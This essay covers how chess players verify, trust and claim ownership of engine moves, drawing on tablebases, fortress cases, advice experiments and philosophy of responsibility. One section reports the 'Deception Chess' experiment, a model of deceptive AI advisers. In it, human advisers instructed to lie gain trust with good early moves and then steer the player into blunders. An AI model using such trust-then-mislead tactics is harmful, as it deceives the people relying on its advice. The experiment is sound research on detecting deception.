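To correct an engine, a player has to notice that something is wrong with its move. Checking that a move doesn't lose is much easier than checking that it beats the alternatives. A player can do both without knowing why the move is good.

In the Berlin position from the opening section, Stockfish's first choice was castling. This lets Black take a pawn with 4...Nxe4, but a club player can work out White's reply without help. White attacks the knight with 5.Re1, it retreats with 5...Nd6, and White wins the pawn back with 6.Nxe5. Black's knight attacks the bishop on b5, but taking it allows 7.Nxc6, which uncovers a check from the rook and wins the queen.

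This kind of check would catch most blunders, but it doesn't prove that castling is sound. The player still couldn't tell whether castling is better than 4.d3, because the difference is at most nine hundredths of a pawn. The player also couldn't say why it is better. Castling makes the king safer, but White could also play 4.d3 and castle a move later.

### Most checks use another machine

A player who doubts an engine's move can check it in several ways.

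| Check | What it can reveal | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play the line out on a board | Whether a feared reply works | The player's own calculation, if no engine is running |
| Search deeper | Errors beyond the reach of the first search | The same engine |
| Ask a second engine | Errors that the two engines don't share | Another engine |
| Look the position up in a tablebase | Any error about the result, with up to seven pieces | A database that a computer built |
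| Test the numbers for consistency | That at least one evaluation is wrong | The same engine and some logic |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives an example of what a deeper search can add. Black's king is in check and has only one legal move. When Stockfish searched 12 half-moves deep, it put Black a little over six pawns ahead. At a depth of 18, it found that Black could force mate in eight moves.

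A newer engine can also correct an older one. The grandmaster Daniel King picked out two key positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged in its match against AlphaZero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) rechecks them with later versions of Stockfish. Versions 12 and 14 both rate one of the positions as equal.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes ways to test whether a chess engine's evaluations are consistent. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. If we swap the colours and mirror the board, the evaluation should stay the same size but favour the other colour. When two evaluations break either rule by a wide margin, at least one must be wrong, and a person can discover this without being able to judge the position. The tests found such failures in Leela, but they can't detect a mistake that an engine makes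 in both evaluations.

Playing the line out is the only check in the table that needs no machine, and it depends on the skill in which engines are furthest ahead of people. The other checks still leave the player some decisions, such as which engine to trust. Stephen of ZackS had learned from experience which engine to trust, but a player can know that about engines without being able to judge the position.

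Players also have less reason to run these checks than they once did. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) describes how players still sometimes doubted engines in closed or strategic positions until Stockfish adopted a neural network in September 2020. After that, they could usually assume the recommended move was the best one, and their preparation shifted from questioning the engine's assessment to understanding it.

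### A win in 517 moves

Tablebases give the clearest examples of moves that are certainly right but that nobody can explain. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position in which a queen and knight beat a rook, bishop and knight, but need 517 moves to force a decisive capture or mate.

A computer builds a tablebase by working backwards. It starts with every checkmate position and finds the positions from which a player can move into one of them. Next it finds the positions in which every move by the defender leads to one of those. It repeats these steps until it finds no new wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

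The tablebase shows that the first of the 517 moves wins and that no other move wins faster. But the only explanation in the tablebase is that White has another winning move after every reply, and so on for 516 more moves. Nobody seems to have turned this into a plan that a person could learn. Since ICCF exempts tablebase wins from the 50-move rule, a correspondence player who reached the position could claim the win without understanding any of the moves.

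Other tablebase results are easy to explain. Suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king on h8. The game is a draw despite White's extra material. The pawn would have to promote on h8, a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the king away from it. If White takes away the king's last squares, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. A player who understands this doesn't need the tablebase, because the argument covers every way White could continue.

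### Fortresses and long plans

The king on h8 is the simplest kind of fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Fortresses are the main area where people have corrected engines. The stronger side may still have an extra rook at the end of every line the engine searches, so the evaluation can stay high at any depth. A person can instead ask whether any piece will ever break through the defence. Edwards's 21.Rb5, which avoided an ending that Black could have blockaded, came from this kind of reasoning.

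*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions, about 16 times as many as in the Berlin search, and evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. According to the paper, an evaluation of three pawns normally means a winning chance of over 99%.

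They gave one position from the game to their own neural network, which, without searching, estimated a 76% chance of a draw and rated the only move that held the draw far above the others. They call the network's understanding humanlike, but a player at home who relied on it would still be using one machine to correct another.

The network also did well on a long plan that a person had found first. In a famous game against Jan Timman, the English grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king from h2 to g5 to help his queen give mate. Most of the major pieces were still in play, and kings are normally kept sheltered at that stage. The network chose Short's move each time. It had learned only from games that programs played against themselves, so it can't have memorized his game.

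*Diversifying AI* (2023) collects more positions that trouble engines. In one, White has a mating attack, and a person can see that none of Black's many ways to delay it helps, but an engine has to calculate them all. In another, White's draw depends on a fortress that experienced players would recognise if extra pieces on the board didn't make it hard to picture. People aren't always better, though. The title of a source for another position calls it a puzzle that neither grandmasters nor engines could solve.

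Current engines may handle many of these positions better, but Stockfish misjudged another fortress against Leela in April 2025, so the switch to neural networks didn't eliminate the weakness. These examples can't show how often engines are wrong, because people collected the positions for being hard for engines. A player who suspects a fortress in every bad position will be wrong most of the time.

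### Advisers told to mislead

Engines make mistakes by accident, but in 2023 members of the forum LessWrong tested whether a player could detect deliberately bad advice. The experiment, "Deception Chess", was a small model of people taking advice from AI systems that might deceive them. A player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, who discussed the moves with the player online. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which.

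The organiser got as far as two games, each with three hours in total.

| | First game | Second game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, probably 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but somewhat inflated |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that one of the liars was honest | Sure that one liar was lying |

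Without advice, Alex would have expected to score about 0.1 against Komodo, so the advice probably helped, even though Alex trusted the wrong person. The liars had mostly recommended good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust. On move 21, one of them talked Alex out of a doubtful queen move that the honest adviser had suggested. Later the honest adviser recommended 30.f7, which would have led to a simple winning ending. The move looked like a sacrifice, so the others distrusted it and Alex turned it down.

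In the second game, Max had already won several pawns when a dishonest adviser suggested taking a rook with 22...Nxa1. The move would let White capture Max's queen, which he could have seen by looking one move ahead. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but the group was short of time and Max played it immediately. He could have kept a winning position by exchanging queens with 22...Qxf2 23.Rxf2 before taking the rook. Max said afterwards that he was sure this adviser was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing the queen.

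The liars' behaviour exposed some of their bad advice, a clue that players don't get when an engine makes a mistake. In the first game, one liar kept recommending the king move Kh1 after everyone else had called it bad. He later explained that he couldn't back down, because nobody had shown a concrete refutation and an honest adviser wouldn't give in to people he believed were lying.

Concrete lines should help an honest adviser too, since a liar has to invent details that others can check, but only if the player can follow the lines. In the second game, the advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead, so they fell back on general principles. The honest adviser found it hard to show that his were better. The organiser worried that dishonest advisers gain an advantage as the skill gap widens. Two games with different players, opponents and advisers can't show that, but they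 give a reason to test it.

### Can players recognise good advice?

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested whether 102 tournament players in Lebanon could tell good advice from bad. Each player saw 20 positions and had to pick the correct evaluation of each from four options, which gave White or Black an advantage of 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. For ten positions the adviser was an international master rated 2335, who was right 75% of the time. For the other ten it was a casual player, who was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

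Before they saw any advice, the stronger half of the players chose correctly 42% of the time and the weaker half 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many tournament players evidently have little judgment of their own to check an engine's evaluation against, at least when they have less than a minute per position.

The master's answers raised both groups' scores by about ten percentage points, to 51% and 43%. A player who copied all of them would have scored 75%. Even when players knew the adviser's rating, they kept their own answer about half the time when they disagreed with the advice.

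Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know which adviser they had. Players who did know mostly ignored the adviser who was a casual player, so they were judging the adviser's reputation more than the answer. The advisers gave only a verdict, without supporting moves, so players might do better if they could see an engine's full line.

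Seeing the right move doesn't always help either. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In some games, a program showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they got no help. Both kinds of help improved results, but players who had just seen the best move made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer to play them. One admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

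A warning that didn't show the move made players think harder and play better afterwards. For experts, it gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move itself. These players could often find the right move once they knew to look for it. That is encouraging for a player who has to catch an engine's rare mistakes, but nothing on the screen shows when the engine has made one.

The engine's move can also be correct and still be bad advice for someone who has to play on alone. In Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, the value of a suggestion depends on what that person will do next:

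benefit of move *a* in position *s* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the player's expected score without help, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected score if the player makes move *a* and then continues without help. Suppose a club player would normally score 0.50 from a position. A sacrifice wins against any defence, but this player would mishandle it and score only 0.45. If the player exchanged queens instead, they would score 0.60. The benefit is −0.05 for the sacrifice and +0.10 for the exchange, so the exchange is the better advice.

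Narayanan and colleagues estimated these scores with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games between people. They then tested the advice with 20 players in 600 games. It improved the play of weak and intermediate players, and it worked as well as Stockfish's advice for strong players. A player who refuses Stockfish's first choice may therefore be right, even if the engine's evaluation is perfect. The argument is weaker in correspondence chess, where the player can consult the engine again on the next move.

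### Do explanations help, or only reassure?

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether reasons help people learn from an engine. They recruited 68 people who knew the rules and left out eight who missed a session or won every game. Each of the remaining 60 got one of four kinds of help:

- no help;
- a highlight on the best move;
- the highlight plus a sentence generated from Stockfish's evaluation, which at the time was a sum of terms such as king danger and mobility;
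- the same, plus explicit notes about captures, checks and checkmates.

On each of three days, everyone played three short endgames alone, three with help and three more alone. The games played alone measured what they had learned.

Neither the highlight alone nor the highlight with sentences from Stockfish's evaluation improved results significantly over no help. Players who also got the notes won significantly more often than those with no help or only the highlight, but not clearly more often than those who got the highlight and sentences without the notes. Every test position was a win in fewer than five moves, so the notes may have helped mainly by teaching people to look for checkmate.

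Das and Chernova's table of significance tests shows that players given only Stockfish's reasons rated their own progress higher on the first two days than players without help did, although they played no better overall. The paper's text contradicts the table and reports no difference. If the table is right, an explanation can make people feel they are learning before their moves improve.

Experts may need explanations for a different reason. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) combined an online experiment with a survey and found that people with more expertise trusted an AI adviser less. They conclude that explanations may be overrated for novices but are vital for experts. This needn't conflict with Das and Chernova's results, because trusting an adviser and playing better without one are different outcomes. An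 expert who distrusts a move can use the explanation to check it, but a novice often doesn't know enough to judge the explanation.

Stockfish's neural network no longer breaks its evaluation down into named terms, so a player who wants a reason for a move may ask a language model to explain it. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a fluent explanation can be wrong or unrelated to how the program chose the move. Even a correct explanation may therefore not show why the engine preferred the move.

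*Beyond Accuracy* shows how unreliable language models could be as a second opinion in late 2025. It reports six models' evaluations of the position in which Black had one legal move and a forced mate. Two gave scores that meant mate, three gave Black a lead of nine to almost sixteen pawns, and one rated the position level. A player who asked only that last model might have received a convincing explanation of why a winning position was equal. Newer models may do better, and a model given an engine's analysis has more information to use.

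To test whether explanations improve players' judgement or only increase their trust in the engine, an experiment would have to include some wrong moves with plausible explanations. Half the players would see the engine's moves alone, and the other half would see them with explanations. If the explanations are useful, the players who see them should reject more of the wrong moves while still accepting the good ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only made them more trusting.

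Players don't always use help in the way that would teach them most, even when they know what that is. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment with 216 chess-club members. All of them got automatic tips at critical moments, but one of the two groups also had a button for requesting more help. The group with the button improved by 30% and the other group by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games, which may account for part of the difference. Both groups learned more than club members who didn't use the training platform.

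Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, found a similar problem among 52,000 online players. They were far more likely to ask for an engine's feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse.

The club players with the button knew they were relying on it too much, but they used it more as the weeks went by. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players picked the version with no tips.

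## Whose move is it when the engine proposed it?

A player can play an engine's move without being able to tell whether the engine is right, and the game record will list that move under the player's name. People who agree about everything that happened in such a game may still disagree about who chose the move, because they have different standards for what counts as choosing. For some, it is enough that the player could have refused. Others require that the player's reasons made a difference, that the engine was working towards the player's aim, or that the player could judge the engine's proposal.

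Philosophers have worked out versions of these requirements in asking when a person is morally responsible for an action. Choosing a chess move is rarely a moral matter, but in both cases a person did something, other causes contributed to it, and we want to know how much of it was the person's own doing.

### The player had the final say

The simplest answer is that the move belongs to the player, because nothing happens on the board until the player accepts it. If Stockfish ranks castling first, the player still has to decide whether to castle. A player who follows the engine has also decided to rely on it, and could stop at any move.

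Fischer and Ravizza (2012) offer some support for this in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*. They argue that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies the theory to weapons and self-driving cars, and uses a coin toss to illustrate what makes a process someone's own. If you knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you have to accept that others will hold you accountable for the result. Likewise, a correspondence player who knowingly copies Stockfish can't blame it for a loss. It would be different if somebody had secretly altered the program to recommend losing moves, because the player never agreed to rely on an altered program.

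But someone who tosses a coin is accountable for the result without having chosen it. Likewise, having the final say makes a player accountable for castling, but it doesn't show that the player judged the move or chose it over 4.d3. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that being present and able to intervene is enough for control, since a person's task might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A player who clicks on the engine's top line isn't doing much more.

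### The player would have moved differently for a reason

One way to test whether a move is the player's is to consider whether the same player would have moved differently if the reasons for the move had changed. This makes more sense than requiring that a different player would have moved differently, and for reasons, which is too strict if taken literally. If the opponent captures a queen and only one move recaptures, every competent player will recapture, and each has a good reason. The move can still be the player's if that player would have noticed and done something else had recapturing allowed mate.

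This is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza mean by a process that responds to reasons. They separate recognising a reason from acting on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house.

Fischer and Ravizza also had to decide how responsive to reasons a person must be, a problem that *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains. Hardly anyone would be responsible for anything if people had to act on every good reason, but a standard that required only one would be too easy to meet. For example, a chess player might copy every engine move except those that put a piece on f7, which he considers an unlucky square. He responds to one consideration, but we wouldn't say he was judging the moves. Fischer and Ravizza therefore chose a middle standard, in which the person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that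 makes sense but needs to be able to act on only some of them.

In the Berlin position, a player might reject 4.Nxe5 because it loses a piece, but accept castling, 4.d3 or 4.Nc3, whichever the engine proposed. If the engine proposes castling and the player accepts, the player has helped rule out the blunder but has not helped choose castling over 4.d3.

The theory is about the process a person actually used, even if a better one was available. Naroditsky could presumably have seen what was wrong with 15.h3, but he played it "blindly" on Rybka's advice, without judging it himself. He may still be responsible for the move, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. The driver can't control the car properly by then, but chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this tracing.

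Conversely, a player can have no alternative and still choose. Suppose a player works out why castling is good and clicks on it, without knowing that a software fault would have entered castling whatever he clicked. He couldn't have played anything else, but his own reasoning produced the move. Fischer and Ravizza use cases like this, which go back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, to argue that responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise.

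### The player set the aim and directed the search

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the machine in the decision-making process. Their tracking condition requires the person and the machine together to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. If either had been different, the system should have behaved differently. They base this condition partly on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different.

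A system can get good results without tracking the right thing. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

In chess, this answer works best for a player who makes the engine examine something it would otherwise have rejected. The engine confirmed Edwards's 12.Bd3 against Lobanov only because he knew the bishop sacrifice behind it and made the engine search the position after the sacrifice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can control an outcome from a distance, so a player may have some control over a move today through an opening they picked months ago.

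We can test for this by imagining a different aim for the player. If Edwards had needed only a draw against Haugen, he would have had less reason to play 9.Nd1 instead of the engines' first choice. A player who always plays the top line would make the same moves even if he needed only a draw.

However, the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must follow. They could be a designer's or programmer's. Stockfish looks for the best result against best play because its developers built it to, no matter who is using it. A move can therefore satisfy the condition without being under the player's control.

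Surprisingly, even a player who copies may meet the condition. If castling lost a piece, Stockfish would not rank it first, and a player who always copies the top line would not castle. The player and the engine together respond very well to the position, even if the player alone doesn't respond to it at all. So whether the player meets the condition depends on whether the engine counts as part of the player's own decision-making process.

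There is a case for counting the engine's calculations as the player's own, since an accountant who uses a calculator has still worked out the tax bill. But if we do, every player with Stockfish gets credit for the same calculations, and the difference between players disappears. I think a fairer test is to keep the engine fixed and ask which changes in the player's own aims and judgements would have changed the move. The accountant passes this test because she decided what to add up.

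### The player could not have judged the move

A patient who takes a prescribed drug has decided to trust the doctor, but hasn't chosen the drug. By the same reasoning, a move is the engine's whenever the player could not have judged it.

In the queen-and-knight ending that takes 517 moves to win, a player has to get the first move from the tablebase. If a faulty copy showed a drawing move instead, the player would play it with the same confidence, because they could not tell by their own judgement which move wins.

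Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar kind of deference in aviation, where pilots in a split-second emergency defer by default to the airliner's collision-avoidance system. A pilot can override the system, under policies that cover when this is justified, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Before the flight, the pilot should check that the equipment will allow an override, or have somebody else check. A pilot who follows the system has not worked out which way to turn, but has good reasons for following it and knows when to override it.

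Some chess players defer in this way. The Danish mathematician who won the fifth freestyle (computer-assisted) tournament relied on Rybka, but he knew that it misjudged pawn endings that were still many moves away, so he looked for those himself. Even when he simply accepted Rybka's choice, he was making an informed decision to trust it there, so the policy should be credited to him even if the moves are credited to Rybka.

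One problem with this answer is that nobody judges everything they rely on. The pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and a grandmaster relies on seconds and opening books. If following unexamined advice made a move somebody else's, many moves by unaided players would belong to their teachers. Whether a player can judge a move also depends on the alternatives. A club player can tell that castling is better than 4.Nxe5, but not whether it is better than 4.d3.

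Calling the move "the engine's" can only mean that the engine's calculation, not the player's judgement, determined which move White played. It can't mean that the engine is accountable for the move.

### Four players and their engines

The answers are easier to compare when we apply them to the same players.

| What the player does | Final say | Response to reasons | Aim and search | Ability to judge |
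| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always plays the first choice | Player's move | Not the player's | Not the player's | Engine's, except for simple moves |
| Picks among equal moves by taste | Player's | Player's, if the taste depends on the position | Player's | Player picks, but engine vouches for the moves |
| Steers towards positions that suit them | Player's | Player's choice of direction | Player's | Engine's for many of the single moves |
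| Refuses a top move and is wrong | Player's | Player's, if the reason was about the position | Player's | Not the engine's |

If a player always plays the engine's first choice, every move is the player's own only by the standard of who has the final say. A grandmaster who did this would be able to judge many of the moves, so the last column doesn't count all of them as the engine's. But the grandmaster would have played whatever was at the top of the list, so the moves aren't responses to the grandmaster's reasons.

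Suppose the engine rates twelve moves as equal and the player picks one that brings a knight to the centre. If the player would choose differently with the centre blocked, that preference responds to the position. A player who always picks the fourth move on the list is just as consistent, but ignores the position. In both cases the engine has already ruled out the losing moves, so the player is choosing among moves the engine rates as safe.

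Naroditsky steered his fourth game by choosing the King's Indian to get a closed centre. The answers differ most on his tenth move, which made the blockade possible. Rybka proposed it, but it served a plan Naroditsky had before Rybka searched the position. If the move belongs to whoever directs the game, it is his. According to the last column, the move is Rybka's if he couldn't have found or checked it without the engine, though the decision to aim for a blocked centre is not.

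In his third game, Naroditsky was wrong to refuse Rybka's 15.Nxa4, but the move he played instead, 15.Ne2, was still his own. His reason concerned the position (an open file for Black), and without it he would presumably have taken Rybka's advice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise allow that a person can fully control a system and use it for something wrong.

His refusal on move 28 of the first game is less clear, because he turned down a good move after losing faith in Rybka. Someone who has stopped trusting an adviser may refuse good and bad advice alike, regardless of the position.

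We can often attribute a player's mistakes more confidently than their good moves. If a player overrules the engine and is wrong, we know the engine didn't choose the move, but if the two agree on a good move, we can't tell from the move which of them chose it.

### Does "to win" explain a move?

Every player wants to win, so that aim can't explain why one player chose a particular move and another chose an equally good one. This answers a player who always plays the engine's first choice and might object that the aim, at least, was their own and the engine helped them achieve it.

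An aim explains a choice between two moves only if it favours one of them. Edwards wanted to beat Osipov, but if a dozen moves offer the same chance of winning, that aim doesn't favour any of them. Something else must have made the difference, such as a plan, a taste, a coin toss or the order in which the engine listed the moves.

A more specific aim might do better. Some players must win, and for others a draw is enough. We can check this with Stockfish's figures for the Berlin position. Let a win be worth 1, a loss 0, and a draw *u*, where *u* is 0 for a player who must win and 1 for a player who only needs to avoid losing.

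value of castling = 0.019 + 0.980*u*

value of 4.d3 = 0.012 + 0.986*u*

Castling is ahead by 0.007 − 0.006*u*, which is positive for every *u* from 0 to 1, so it is the right move for both of those players and everyone in between. A player who must win and chooses 4.d3 believes Stockfish's numbers are wrong for this opponent, perhaps because the opponent knows the endgame after castling by heart. The need to win wouldn't explain the move without that belief, which didn't come from the engine.

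In *Games*, the philosopher Nguyen (2020) distinguishes the goal of a game from a person's purpose in playing it, which explains why we learn so little about a particular player from their wish to win. The rules set the goal, and players adopt it when they sit down to play. Their purposes differ, and may include money, fame, exercise or an enjoyable evening. Nguyen calls it achievement play when people play because they want to win or want what winning brings, and striving play when they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle.

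Part of his evidence that striving play exists is his own racquetball games with his spouse. He tries as hard as he can to win, but he would turn down free lessons that would put him far ahead, because the games would stop being fun. Someone who cared only about winning would take the lessons.

If copying Stockfish gives the best results, an achievement player has every reason to do it. For a striving player, copying the engine skips the struggle, like taking a taxi in a marathon. In *use of engines in correspondence games*, a Lichess forum member asks "why bother playing at all" with an engine's help. Edwards would presumably answer that the struggle has moved to research and long plans.

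In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen adds that players and spectators can both appreciate how well an elegant move solves a problem, but only the player who finds it has the experience of coming up with it, using abilities that were just enough for the task. A player who copies one of Leela's fortresses can admire it as much as anyone, but only as a spectator.

A player's purpose can also explain a move when the goal of winning can't. A player who wants an interesting game will choose the sharper of two equally good moves. But purposes can't guide every move. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept slipping him money so that the game wouldn't end. A chess player who turned down a simple win to prolong the struggle would be making the same mistake. During the game, players have to treat winning as if it were their ultimate aim, so their other purposes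 can only decide between equally good moves.

### What the rules count

The rules of chess mostly regulate when a player may get help, so they don't settle who chose a move. In over-the-board games, FIDE forbids players to analyse the game on another chessboard, even though that analysis could be entirely their own work. Yet it allows them to play engine moves they memorised beforehand. In its online arena, FIDE also bans software assistance and consulting other people during a game.

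In ICCF play, the result belongs to the player, whatever the source of the moves. Even a clerical error counts. Edwards gained a full point from one, although presumably neither his opponent nor an engine had chosen that move.

Suppose a player castles because Stockfish suggests it, once in an ICCF game and once in an over-the-board tournament. The player has the same role in choosing the move both times, but only the second is cheating. Enforcement may explain the difference better than any view about who chose the move. A Lichess forum member believes ICCF allows engines because it can't stop people from using them, and the thread also describes Lichess's own ban as very hard to enforce.

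### What one hint is worth

FIDE's ban covers even a single piece of advice. Keren (2026) gives a good reason for this in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* He ran games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, and let a copy rated 3190 replace a few of White's moves. Each average below comes from a million games. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each score to a rating difference, then subtracts the difference without hints.

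| Hints per game | White's average score | Gain in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One at a random moment | 0.512 | None |
| Five at random moments | 0.585 | About 50 |
| One at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 | About 140 |
| Two at well-chosen moments | 0.822 | About 255 |

People would probably gain less, because they are worse than the weakened engine at winning good positions. Keren estimates from Lichess games between players rated about 1500 that one well-timed hint would give a human a score of about 0.63, a gain of roughly 85 rating points. This estimate is a correction to the engine results, not an experiment with people, and it doesn't show how much a hint would help a grandmaster, whose own move is more often good enough.

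Counting moves doesn't measure how much each one matters. The hint was worth almost three times as much as five random ones, but in a 40-move game it replaces only 2.5% of White's moves, so a count would suggest that White decided nearly everything. Measuring each side's share in bits has the same weakness.

Most of the hint's value came from its timing, since one hint from the same helper at a random moment added nothing. In Keren's games, the strong engine's side also chose the moment. If a player had recognised the critical position and then asked for help, the count of moves would be the same, but the player would have contributed the timing that made the hint valuable.

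Counting the engine's moves can also understate the player's role. A correspondence player who accepts the engine's first choice on 38 moves out of 40 may have decided the game with the other two, or with the choice of opening. And an engine can help a great deal without proposing any moves, as it did for the experts who were told only that a moment was critical and chose every move themselves.
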